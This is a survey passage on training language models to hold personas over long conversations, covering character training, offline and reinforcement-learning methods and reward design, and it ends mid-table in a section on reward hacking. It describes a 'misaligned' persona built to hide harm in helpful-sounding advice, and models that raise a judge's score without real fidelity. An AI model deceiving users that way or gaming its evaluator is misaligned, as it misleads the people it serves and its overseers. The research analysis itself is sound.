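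In one sample, both annotators gave full marks for coherence to a reply that asked a question the other speaker had already answered. The speaker had mentioned having a dog since becoming a vet, and later mentioned living in Florida. The trained Llama replied that it loved Florida and had a dog named Pedro, then asked whether the speaker had any pets. The trained versions of two smaller models also brought up Pedro at that point. The study scored only single replies, so it provides no evidence about drift.

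### Personas in the prompt and personas in the weights

The persona in that study changed from one example to the next, so the model could lower its loss only by using the profile. If every example has the same persona, the profile doesn't help, and the model can learn the character as its default behaviour. A team can then remove the persona from x. The loss function is the same in both cases, but the first trains a model to follow whatever profile it is given, while the second trains it to play one character without a profile.

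A model trained to play personas from written profiles can switch to a new one without further training, but the profile has to stay in its context, where its influence may weaken as the conversation grows. A model fine-tuned on a single persona doesn't need a profile, but it can't take on another persona without further training, and it may keep the first persona's voice when a user asks for something else. A high score for one kind of model therefore doesn't show that the other kind would work.

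### Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete public account of training a persona into a model's weights. Large AI companies use "character training" to shape how their assistants behave but don't publish the full method. The paper applies a three-stage version to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model was trained separately on eleven personas, producing 33 trained models. Eight of the personas mainly concern manner, such as being sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant or remorseful. The other three concern values: a "flourishing" assistant that puts humanity's wellbeing first and tells hard truths, a "loving" one, and a "misaligned" one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

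The first stage is to write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's earlier constitutions instead contained instructions for choosing between two replies. First-person statements can go straight into a prompt as a role for the model to play.

In the second stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as a teacher and answers a set of prompts in character. Its system prompt contains the constitution and an instruction not to disclose its traits or comment on them. Its answers are the preferred replies. The rejected replies come from the model being trained, which answers the same prompts without the constitution. The prompts combine an existing instruction dataset with new ones written to bring out each trait. The training examples leave out the constitution, so the model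 learns to show the character without being told to. The team used DPO with β = 0.1, an additional penalty for moving away from the original model, and a supervised loss on the preferred replies with a weight of 0.1. The training data for each persona was about six million tokens.

In the third stage, the model writes about its own character. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, producing 10,000 self-reflections such as letters to its earlier self, diary entries and Wikipedia-style biographies. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half of them the copies can talk about anything, and in the other half they are invited to reflect on themselves. Shorter conversations were less creative than the team wanted, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand, like the attractor states described earlier. Training ends with supervised fine-tuning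 on these 12,000 texts, about eight million tokens.

Maiya and colleagues included the conversations because the prose in them was much more varied than in the self-reflections. Both speakers have the same character and neither has a reason to challenge it, so the conversations don't show a persona under pressure.

### How firmly the character holds

To measure what training had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without saying which it had chosen. GLM 4.5 Air then guessed the choice from the reply. The team used 25,000 such replies to rank the traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the models had ended up with similar preferences. Training also suppressed opposing traits that the constitutions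 never mentioned.

The main robustness test took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A separate classifier then predicted the persona from the reply. Models with the constitution in their system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering the models' activations towards the persona was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models did best on average.

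This kind of robustness isn't always desirable. Another of the eight instructions, "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", is a reasonable request from a user. An assistant that stays sarcastic after this request scores better, but many users would call it rigid. The test shows that the character has become the default, and a team has to decide separately which requests should override it.

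A second test is closer to the problem of drift. The original, untrained model answered a question, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more", with the bland first answer in its context as if it were its own. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was as follows:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
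| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-generated text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This matters because models tend to imitate their own earlier replies. The fully trained models mostly returned to character after one out-of-character reply. The third stage seems to be responsible, but it also added eight million tokens of training, and Maiya and colleagues didn't compare it with an equal amount of extra DPO. The test is also only two turns long, so it can't show whether the character would recover after ten bland replies.

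In paired comparisons, GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of cases. It preferred the trained models to the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is close to chance. GLM also wrote the preferred replies used in training, so it may favour models that sound like itself. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and call for human raters.

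### Effects on general ability

Maiya and colleagues tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores for two of them: TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
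| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The misaligned persona did worst, which may be by design, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading answers. Maiya and colleagues report no notable losses from the other personas, which holds for most scores, but Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both benign personas, far more than the standard error of 1.2. A team that trains a kind, supportive character should check whether the model has become less accurate. With the same two personas, Qwen also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Character training is unlikely to improve that ability so much, so the change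 may come from how the model handles the test's format. The benchmarks didn't cover programming, creative writing or work as an agent.

Assigned personas usually drift towards the model's default persona. Open Character Training changes that default, so it should remove one source of drift. But the Assistant Axis work found that default personas drift too. Ko and Geiping cite an argument that the usual assistant is an underspecified character, which the model fills in from inconsistent examples. A detailed constitution and thousands of self-descriptions might make the character more stable, but this would have to be tested in long conversations.

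### Ten replies in a classroom

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EduPersona*, ran a longer test of personas trained into a model's weights. They started with 1,308 classroom dialogues, with 12,814 teacher-student exchanges from Chinese, mathematics and English lessons. A language model kept the content of the students' replies but rewrote them in ten styles, one for a high and one for a low level of each Big Five trait. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train three models on each persona separately, producing 30 fine-tuned models.

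A GPT-4o judge scored persona consistency from 0 to 1. On single replies to held-out dialogues, training raised the average from 0.795 to 0.841 for Qwen3, from 0.723 to 0.834 for InternLM3 and from 0.677 to 0.837 for a DeepSeek model. In a simulated English lesson of ten student replies, the researchers removed the persona instructions. The trained Qwen3 averaged 0.920, and all three trained models stayed at 0.8 or above in the second half. GPT-4o, which had no persona training, averaged 0.480 and fell below 0.5 in the later replies.

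The result shows that the persona was in the weights, but not that training beats prompting, because the prompt containing GPT-4o's only description of the persona had been removed. A fair comparison would leave the prompt in place, as any developer who relies on one would.

The judge also scored only the student's final reply each time and was instructed not to use earlier turns as reference. A student that contradicted an earlier answer, or gave nearly the same answer ten times, could still score well.

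Some personas were harder than others, with highly conscientious students scoring 0.731 after training and highly anxious ones 0.901. Zhu and colleagues suggest that organised, complete answers resemble a model's normal manner and so look less like a student's. The judge may also widen the gap, because it is instructed to penalise formulaic expression, and a conscientious student's careful answer can look formulaic.

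### Simulated public meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) converted Zoom recordings of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and district council sessions into transcripts with named speakers, 1.72 million words in total. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B to produce a given speaker's next contribution. One version of the data had tags for what each contribution did, such as proposing a motion, and the other had none. The comparison models received detailed prompts but no fine-tuning.

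The models then simulated whole meetings, with the speakers taking turns in a fixed order. A classifier trained on the real transcripts predicted the speaker of each line. Merrill and Srivastava measured drift as the change in the classifier's accuracy between the first and last tenth of a meeting. Three models, three institutions and two versions of the data gave 18 comparisons. The average size of the change was 0.128 without training and 0.080 with it, and the change was smaller with training in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

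This is modest evidence, because 12 or more improvements out of 18 would occur about 12% of the time even if training made no difference. The largest gains were in the court hearings, where the untrained GPT model's accuracy fell by 0.448 with tags and 0.383 without. After training, it rose by 0.127 with tags and fell by 0.034 without. Llama hardly drifted without training and drifted slightly more on average with it.

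A second measure was the share of a speaker's lines that a classifier accepted as that person's own. Training raised this share from 26–38% to 51–61%, depending on the model and the tags. But it didn't make the share steadier over a meeting, and in four of the six settings the average change grew. The trained speakers often became more recognisable as the meeting went on, and a drift measure that ignores direction counts this improvement as drift. Merrill and Srivastava point out that training examples always included earlier dialogue, so the nearly empty history at the start of a meeting was less like what the models had been trained on.

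Although the simulations were long, the history given to the models in both training and the meetings contained at most the latest 1,024 tokens, a small fraction of a real meeting. The study therefore shows that a persona can persist over many turns when the context stays short, but it doesn't test long contexts, where dilution would weaken the persona.

The study also compared how much training and the prompt each contributed. The classifiers accepted 32% of the lines from untrained models given a full prompt and tagged data. They accepted 34% from trained models with no system prompt and 64% from trained models with the full prompt. Removing a list of statistics about the speaker's habits from that prompt raised the share to 89%. Training had taught the models a good deal of each person's manner, but they still needed a prompt.

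The effect of training on responsiveness depended on the model. GPT-5 judged whether speakers addressed the questions they were asked. The share of suitable responses rose from about 47% to 80% for Qwen and from about 55% to 66% for GPT-OSS, but fell from about 83% to 66% for Llama. Llama had been the most responsive model before training, and its responsiveness may have fallen because it learned to imitate real meetings, where people often don't respond to what others say.

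### When offline training is enough

These methods are offline, meaning that the conversations in the training data are fixed and don't depend on what the model would have said. They work best with plenty of material. Of the studies above, Open Character Training used about 14 million tokens for each persona, and each student in *EduPersona* learned from roughly 7,700 exchanges. A company with years of transcripts from its customer advisers may have enough, but a team with only a one-page description of a brewery manager has to generate the material first, and its model will copy the generator's faults.

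A persona trained into the weights also has to stay the same long enough to justify the work, because any change to it requires new data and another round of training.

Conversation length is the hardest limit to overcome. Offline training gives a model no practice in recovering from its own weak replies, and each weak reply makes another more likely. This effect has little time to build up in a conversation of five or ten turns. The reinforcement learning that Shea and Yu used has the same limit because it trains on a fixed set of conversations.

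Teams can extend offline training somewhat by building preference pairs that teach the model to recover from slips. They take a conversation in which the persona has already slipped, prefer a reply that returns to character, and reject one that continues the slip. They can also let the trained model generate new conversations, build pairs from its current mistakes, and train again. After several cycles, this comes close to reinforcement learning. Abdulhai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and KTO, a method that learns from single replies labelled good or bad, as baselines for reinforcement learning.

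A team can test whether it has reached the limit of its offline data by scoring the model's thirtieth reply twice, once after the first part of a held-out dialogue and once after a conversation the model generated itself, with the same persona and similar topics. If the reply is poor in both cases, more or better examples may help. If it is poor only after the model's own conversation, the model needs training on the histories it produces.

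## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own conversations, which offline training does not. Abdulhai and colleagues found that it reduced inconsistency far more than imitation did for simulated patients and students. It added nothing for ordinary conversation partners, because imitation had already removed almost all of the inconsistency.

### The conversation as a series of decisions

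At each turn t, the model faces a state

s_t = (p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

made up of the persona, the conversation so far and the partner's latest message. Its action is a whole reply, r_t. A judge gives the reply a reward R_t between 0 and 1, and the partner's answer completes the next state. Training tries to maximise the expected total

E[R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + … + γ^{T−1}R_T]

where T is the number of replies and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Each reply becomes part of the next state, so it can affect every reward that follows. If a patient thanks the therapist for curing him in his third reply, he loses the reward for that reply and makes further cheerful replies more likely.

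Training updates only the weights of the model playing the persona, not its partner's. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which developers train an assistant against a fixed simulated user.

Suppose a team wants a model to play Marek, a widowed bus driver, among other personas. The current model plays Marek for ten replies while a fixed model plays a counsellor, and a judge then scores Marek's replies. The current model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so a second conversation from the same opening goes differently.

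A reply's advantage is how much better its results are than the training program predicted, and it is negative if they are worse. The program adjusts the model's weights to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The team then discards the conversations, generates new ones with the updated model and repeats the cycle.

Generating new conversations during training keeps the data matched to the model's current faults. Early on, Marek may often give the counsellor advice about sleep. Once the model stops doing this, the fault disappears from the rollouts and the updates concentrate on the remaining faults, whereas a fixed dataset would go on correcting it.

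### Proximal policy optimisation

A few lucky or unlucky conversations could push the model a long way in the wrong direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a method, PPO, that limits how far each update can go. It compares the reply's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated it:

ρ_t = π(r_t | s_t) / π_old(r_t | s_t)

and maximises

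J_PPO = E[min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)]

where A_t is the advantage and clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.2, making a reply with an advantage of 1 more likely raises the objective only until the reply is 1.2 times as likely as before. If the advantage is −1, making the reply less likely helps only until it is 0.8 times as likely. If that bad reply has instead become 1.5 times as likely, the objective takes the unclipped value of −1.5 because it is lower than the clipped value of −1.2, so the gradient still pushes the reply's probability down.

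To calculate advantages, PPO normally trains a second model, the critic, which predicts the total reward still to come from a state. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way of using these predictions, generalised advantage estimation. Writing V for the critic's prediction, it computes

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

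where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on later rewards instead of the critic's next prediction.

Suppose that before Marek replies "Not too bad, thanks for asking," the critic predicts six more points for the conversation. The judge finds no contradiction and gives the reply 1 point. After the reply, the critic predicts only three more, because bland replies often led to lapses in training. With γ = 1, δ_t is 1 + 3 − 6 = −2. PPO can therefore make a reply less likely even though the judge accepted it, provided the critic's predictions are good.

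Trainers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, like the KL term in the derivation of DPO. This helps preserve fluency and general ability while the reward trains the model to keep the persona.

Treating a whole reply as one action makes the ratio very sensitive to length. If each token in a 50-token reply becomes 1% more likely, the whole reply becomes 1.64 times as likely, well beyond the clipping limit. Many implementations therefore clip each token separately and give all tokens in a reply the same advantage. Turn-PPO, a method covered in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), keeps the whole reply as the action. *VETTA* (2026) combines the reply and token levels, using a critic that makes separate estimates for each. It centres the token advantages within each reply, then adds them to the reply's advantage. This lets training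 distinguish "I work days" from the harmless words around it, although *VETTA* tested the method on agent tasks, not personas.

### Group relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, GRPO, for training models on mathematics. It has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the expected reward. For dialogue, the model can hold G conversations with the same persona and opening. Conversation i, with total reward R_i, has the advantage

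A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

GRPO then maximises

J_GRPO = E[(1/G) Σ_i (min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref))]

where ρ_i is the probability ratio for conversation i, π_ref is the fixed reference model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

If four conversations with Nora, the depressed nurse, have consistency scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 produce the same advantages, so GRPO would still reinforce the best of those conversations even though Nora has lost her character in all four. It can also magnify tiny differences among four excellent conversations, and a group in which every score is the same provides no training signal.

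### Sharing credit between turns

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a conversation the same advantage. If the conversation that scored 0.9 had nine good replies and one in which Nora worked in an office, training would reinforce all ten. Over many conversations, replies like the office one should appear more often in low-scoring conversations, and training should eventually suppress them, but this is slow, and the judge has already located the error. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) also describes a single advantage for the whole sequence as simple and robust but slow to credit important early steps.

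Rewarding each reply only for its own score avoids this problem but ignores the reply's effects on later turns. Nora's vague answer in turn 3 would get full credit even if it regularly led to a change of character in turn 5. Adding up the rewards from turn t onwards accounts for such effects. The total also depends on how many turns are left, so trainers need to compare it with totals from the same point in other conversations.

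Comparing alternative replies fairly would require generating several from the same state at every turn. With eight alternatives at each of ten turns, this produces more than a billion conversations. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for long emotional-support dialogues, rejects this approach because it takes too much computation. It also avoids a critic, because errors in a critic's predictions can accumulate over a long dialogue. For each reply, it instead combines the normalised total of rewards from that turn onwards with the reply's immediate reward relative to others in the group. MT-GRPO makes a similar compromise for models that use tools, combining feedback on each turn with the final outcome.

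These methods need rewards for individual turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes one system that uses an LLM judge and another, ITPO, that infers turn rewards from the final outcome without training a separate reward model. Persona training has an advantage because prompt-to-line consistency already scores each reply. The score identifies the line that broke the persona, but the trainer still has to estimate which earlier lines led to the break.

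### The experiment of Abdulhai and colleagues

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the same three roles in which they had tested untrained models. For each role, they began with supervised fine-tuning on dialogues written by three small models, then continued training with either PPO or KTO. PPO used prompt-to-line consistency, judged by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as its reward. KTO, the offline method, learned from consistency scores rounded to 0 or 1. They chose prompt-to-line consistency because they considered it closest to human judgement and because it takes less computation than the other two measures.

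Supervised training took about half an hour for each role on at least two H100 or H200 processors, and KTO took about five hours. PPO took about ten hours on three H200s or five H100s (roughly 30 H200-hours or 50 H100-hours), with two of the processors running only the judge. Generating and scoring the original dialogues took more processor time, at two to three days on two processors for each role.

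For the final test, the trained models held 40 new conversations in each role, based on ten personas. The table gives average prompt-to-line consistency, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Role | Untrained | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 (0.249) | 0.980 (0.042) | 0.968 (0.062) | 0.981 (0.041) |
| Student | 0.824 (0.132) | 0.826 (0.296) | 0.585 (0.285) | 0.994 (0.025) |
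| Patient | 0.657 (0.207) | 0.561 (0.305) | 0.339 (0.242) | 0.904 (0.154) |

In open conversation, PPO beat supervised training by only 0.001, which is far too small to be meaningful. Almost all the improvement there came from half an hour of supervised training. Supervised training didn't help the students on average and may have made the patients worse, although chance could produce a drop of 0.096 in a test of this size. PPO beat supervised training by 0.168 for students and 0.343 for patients. These differences are much larger than sampling error would suggest, even allowing for the dependence between conversations with the same persona.

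PPO also made the results more consistent. For students, the standard deviation fell from 0.296 after supervised training to 0.025 after PPO, so the judge can have rated very few conversations badly. Results for patients still varied a good deal.

Abdulhai and colleagues report relative increases in consistency of 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%. The first is for open conversation, where consistency rose from 0.619 to 0.981. Their abstract instead says that the method reduces inconsistency by "over 55%". Inconsistency is one minus consistency, so in open conversation it fell from 0.381 to 0.019, or by about 95%.

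| Role | Rise in consistency over untrained | Fall in inconsistency from untrained | Fall in inconsistency from supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 58.5% | 95% | 5% |
| Student | 20.6% | 97% | 97% |
| Patient | 37.6% | 72% | 78% |

By this calculation, inconsistency fell by far more than 55% in every role. The abstract's figure is true but misleading, and it may be the rise in consistency for open conversation, reported as a fall in inconsistency. The last column is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to add reinforcement learning to supervised training.

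#### Why imitation worked in one role and failed in another

The quality of the training data doesn't fully explain the supervised scores. The judge had accepted about 82% of the conversation partners' lines in that data, and the model trained on them scored 98% in that role. The corresponding figures were 69% and 83% for students, and 73% and 56% for patients. The model may have scored so high as a conversation partner because it learned to produce friendly, general lines, which rarely contradict anyone's profile.

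Patients may have fallen below the level of their training data because the model's own slips accumulated. Reinforcement learning should fix this, and the PPO result is consistent with that explanation. But PPO also had a different training signal and far more computing time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training the model on its own conversations. A useful control would be to have the supervised model generate new conversations, then fine-tune it without PPO on the replies that the same judge accepts.

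It is hard to explain why KTO lowered the patients' score from 0.561 to 0.339, since it started from the supervised model and learned from consistency labels. The cause may be unsuitable settings or differences between the stored lines and the model's own replies. One failed baseline is weak evidence against offline preference training in general, especially as KTO did well in open conversation.

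What PPO trained on is also somewhat unclear. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the model generated full dialogues between updates and that the judge scored them, but their appendix describes training data in which the model predicts the next line from a given history. This may refer only to the supervised stage. If it also applied to PPO, the model learned to write single replies in conversations that other models had started, which would be much less than training over whole conversations.

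The appendix also lists the trained model as Llama 3 8B, while the main text lists it as Llama 3.1 8B. The untrained scores are for Llama 3.1. If the trained models were built on Llama 3, their gains over the untrained model include a difference between the two base models. This wouldn't affect comparisons among the three training methods.

#### What the test shared with the training

The same judge, using the same question, supplied both the reward and the final score. The results therefore show that PPO raised the score it was trained to raise, but not whether the model became more faithful or just learned what this judge accepts. The score of 0.994 is a reason for caution because this judge sometimes marks good student lines as contradictions, so a student who was merely faithful would probably have scored lower. The trained model may have learned to avoid wording that triggers these false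 alarms.

Human raters saw some of the trained models' dialogue, and Abdulhai and colleagues say the ratings support the improvement. However, the published agreement figures combine trained and untrained dialogue, so they don't show how much more consistent people found the trained patients. Abdulhai and colleagues also set out to compute all three consistency measures after training, but they report averages only for prompt-to-line consistency. Averages for line-to-line consistency would have been useful because training didn't reward the model for remembering facts it had invented.

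The test reused existing personas and the original conversation partner. Changing the personas, the partner and the judge one at a time would show how much the high scores depend on each. The untrained model's scores are identical to those in the first survey of untrained models, so they probably come from those earlier dialogues rather than from new conversations with the same ten personas. This makes the comparison with the untrained model less exact than the one between PPO and supervised training.

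### A second test, and training without a reward

Xu and colleagues re-implemented this kind of multi-turn training with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with other methods on public role-play tests. On CharacterBench, which scores eleven aspects of role-play from 1 to 5, PPO reached 3.39 and supervised fine-tuning 3.00. On the persona questions of another test, CharacterEval, PPO scored 3.47 and supervised fine-tuning 2.90. PPO's advantage therefore isn't limited to one base model or to the judge that supplied the reward, though both tests still rely on judge models.

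Their own method keeps the practice on self-generated conversations but drops the reward. One copy of the model, the student, holds a conversation with only a short summary of its character. A slowly updated copy, the teacher, reads the same conversation with the full profile and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

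L = Σ_k [(1 − α_k) KL(π_S ‖ π_T) + α_k KL(π_T ‖ π_S)]

where π_S is the student, π_T the teacher and k a token in the student's reply. The weight α_k is small when the teacher is confident, for instance in the middle of a catchphrase, and the student then has to match its choice closely. When the teacher is unsure, α_k is larger and the loss encourages the student to keep a range of options.

This method scored 3.51 on CharacterBench. A model that learned from a separate 72-billion-parameter teacher, on conversations it hadn't generated itself, scored 3.27. The comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from training a model on its own conversations, whether or not the training signal is a reward. But the test used short summaries, which favour Xu and colleagues' method because it trains a model specifically to work from them. The method also uses a judge, GPT-5.1, to remove conversations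 that went badly out of character before training on the rest.

### Other designs for the reward

Other teams have used rewards that differ from a yes-or-no verdict on each line. *Living the Novel* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to speak as characters from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted GRPO to role-play in general. *CUSTOMERSIM* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated online shoppers, and *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated customers who contact a merchant's customer service.

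| Study | What the reward measures | What the model generates for scoring | Comparison | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Similarity to an in-character reply | One reply | 3.13 out of 5 (prompted) | 3.58 |
| Tang and colleagues | Attention to relevant persona details, overlap with a reference reply | One reply | 3.67 out of 5 (supervised) | 4.04 |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues | Correct purchase decision, reasoning, human-like language | Whole conversation | 62.5% (supervised) | 65.2% |
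| Chen and colleagues | Match with a real customer's interest over time | Whole conversation | 57.6% (supervised) | 79.0% |

The tests differ, so the scores can't be compared between rows. The last two rows give the share of conversations in which the simulated customer made the right decision.

#### Rewards for single replies

Huang and colleagues had a larger model write two answers to each question put to Captain Nemo or another character. One was in character, and the other sounded generic or stepped outside the story. The reward for the trained model's own answer o was

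R(o) = 0.7 [sim(o, o⁺) − sim(o, o⁻)] + 0.3 [form(o, o⁺) − form(o, o⁻)]

where o⁺ and o⁻ are the good and bad examples, sim compares meaning and form compares wording. It is cheap to compute and requires no judge during training. But it measures closeness to one acceptable answer, so a different answer that Nemo might equally well have given earns less.

Huang and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-7B for each of four characters. Persona training alone raised the average score on CharacterBox, a role-play test, from 3.13 to 3.58. A memory that withheld later events in the novel raised it slightly more on its own, to 3.61. The full system, which included the memory and a second round of reinforcement learning, reached 4.22. They call self-training the key driver of persona quality, but these figures suggest the memory was at least as important.

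GRPO rewards the best reply in a group even when the whole group is bad. To address this, Tang and colleagues divide the reward into a task part, which they compare within the group, and a style part, which they compare with the character's running average from earlier training. In the example with Nora, suppose her average style score is 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.158. A style score of 0.4 then has an advantage of −1.90, even if it is the best in its group. They also add a generic reply, written without the persona, to each group so that in-character replies are compared with something worse.

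However, the method as described also standardises the style scores again within the group. This would cancel the comparison with the running average, because standardising removes any earlier shift or change of scale. If the program does this, the method has to rely mostly on the generic reply.

Training Qwen3-8B with the new method on only 650 examples raised its average CharacterBench score from 3.70 to 4.04. PPO reached 3.90, ordinary GRPO 3.83, and supervised training 3.67, slightly below the untrained model. Removing the split reward from the new method lowered its score to 3.81, and removing the generic reply lowered it to 3.94. The training examples also came from CharacterBench. On SocialBench, which was not used in training, the average rose from 0.769 to 0.802.

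As the model's persona improved, its engagement score fell from 3.27 to 3.13 and its human-likeness score from 3.45 to 3.30. The model was trained only on single replies, so its gains in character don't show that it would drift less over a long conversation.

#### Decisions that a program can check

Pruksachatkun and colleagues avoid some of the uncertainty of a judge by giving each shopper preferences and dealbreakers that correspond to a catalogue of 468 products. A program can then check whether the shopper made the right decision, which is to buy a recommended product that meets the requirements or to leave if none was offered. Their reward combines the result of this check with a judge's score for the shopper's reasoning, a classifier's score for human-like language, and smaller terms for format and length. Every token the shopper produces in a conversation receives the same total reward.

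They trained Gemma 3 4B on women's clothing only, with 100 steps of supervised learning followed by 100 of reinforcement learning. The second stage used eight conversations per persona and took 5.48 hours on two H200s. They report that correct decisions rose from 41.7% to 65.2%.

The untrained model's 41.7% average appears to include women's clothing, where it scored 81.2%, while the trained models' averages leave that category out. On the other four categories, the untrained model averages 34.2%, the supervised model 62.5% and the model with reinforcement learning 65.2%. The overall gain is therefore larger than reported, but reinforcement learning contributed less than three points of it. With one conversation for each persona in these categories, the standard error of that difference would be about four points, so reinforcement learning may have added nothing. The evidence is stronger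 that training on clothing carried over to laptops, watches and games.

The reward for human-like language didn't make the simulated shopper talk more like a human. Human shoppers mention about 3.0 requirements in their first message. The untrained model mentioned 5.2, and after both stages of training it mentioned 5.7. A prompt asking for a more human style reduced this to 1.8, but it also made the model worse at following its persona, cutting correct decisions from 41.7% to 24.9%.

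#### Following the path of a real conversation

Chen and colleagues train a model to play a customer whose interest changes as a real customer's did, rather than rewarding it for constancy. They trained on 8,040 real sessions between customers and merchants, each 3 to 15 turns long, in which another model had rated the customer's interest at every turn. The trained model starts from the same customer profile, talks to a fixed assistant and produces a reply and an interest score at each turn. It earns a reward for ending with the same interest as the real customer, for having its interest scores follow a similar path and for keeping to the required format.

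The path reward allows for differences in pace. If the real customer's interest goes 1, 2, 3, 3 and the simulated customer's goes 1, 1, 2, 3, a comparison by position finds a total difference of 2. Dynamic time warping, a method for aligning sequences that move at different speeds, finds a difference of 0. The reward is

R_path = η exp[−a(D + b|T̂ − T|)/T]

where D is the difference after alignment, T and T̂ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and a and b set the strength of the penalties. The factor η lowers the reward for customers whose interest hardly changes.

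GRPO first turns the total reward into one advantage A for the conversation. Chen and colleagues then adjust it for each turn:

A_t = A − λ|A| tanh(κc_t)

Here c_t measures how far the simulated customer departs from the real one from turn t onwards, κ sets the sensitivity to that departure, and λ limits the size of the adjustment. With λ = 0.5 and tanh(κc_t) = 0.8, an advantage of 1 shrinks to 0.6 and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.4. So turns that lead the simulated customer away from the real one's behaviour are rewarded less in a good conversation and penalized more in a bad one.

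The main test was whether the simulated customer left contact details when the real one did. The table shows the results as the researchers removed parts of the training.

| Training | Correct outcomes | Customers who left contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.0% | 50.3% |
| Without adjusting credit by turn | 78.7% | 49.5% |
| Without multi-turn reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 52.8% |
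| Supervised only | 57.6% | 12.2% |

In the real sessions, 51.2% of customers left their details. The multi-turn part added nearly five points, but most of the improvement over supervised training remained without it. Adjusting credit by turn added only 0.3 points to accuracy, though it also brought conversation lengths, and conversion rates within groups of similar customers, closer to the real ones. For short conversations with a good overall reward, the choice of reward seems to matter much more than elaborate credit assignment.

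In the paper's main comparison, its model had an F1 score of 79.6, against 68.2 for the best other model. A simulator whose customers always left their details would score about 67.8, so the best competitor barely beat a trivial strategy. The human test is more convincing. Annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile and had to pick the real one. They were right 61.8% of the time when the supervised model produced the simulated conversation and 49.5% of the time after reinforcement learning, which is no better than guessing.

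Three commercial role-play models did poorly on the main test. The customers they played left contact details in only 10% to 26% of conversations, so staying in character didn't make them behave like real customers. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* also rewards appropriate change, in a model that tracks its user's preferences. Its reward has separate terms for preserving what the model knows about the user and for revising it at the right time.

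For a simulated patient, the equivalent would be a reward for improving at the pace of real patients, rather than instantly or never. This would require transcripts of real therapy with reliable ratings of each patient's state, which are much harder to obtain than customer-service records.

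## Preventing the model from exploiting the reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Persona training is prone to it because the reward usually comes from a judge model, and reinforcement learning reinforces whatever that judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. For example, the reward that Abdulhai and colleagues used didn't require a reply to answer the other speaker.

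### How a bad reply can score well

Suppose a therapist asks Nora, the depressed night-shift nurse, "Did you eat today?" Each of these answers would probably pass a judge that checks each reply separately against her profile.

| Fault | Nora's answer | Why the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
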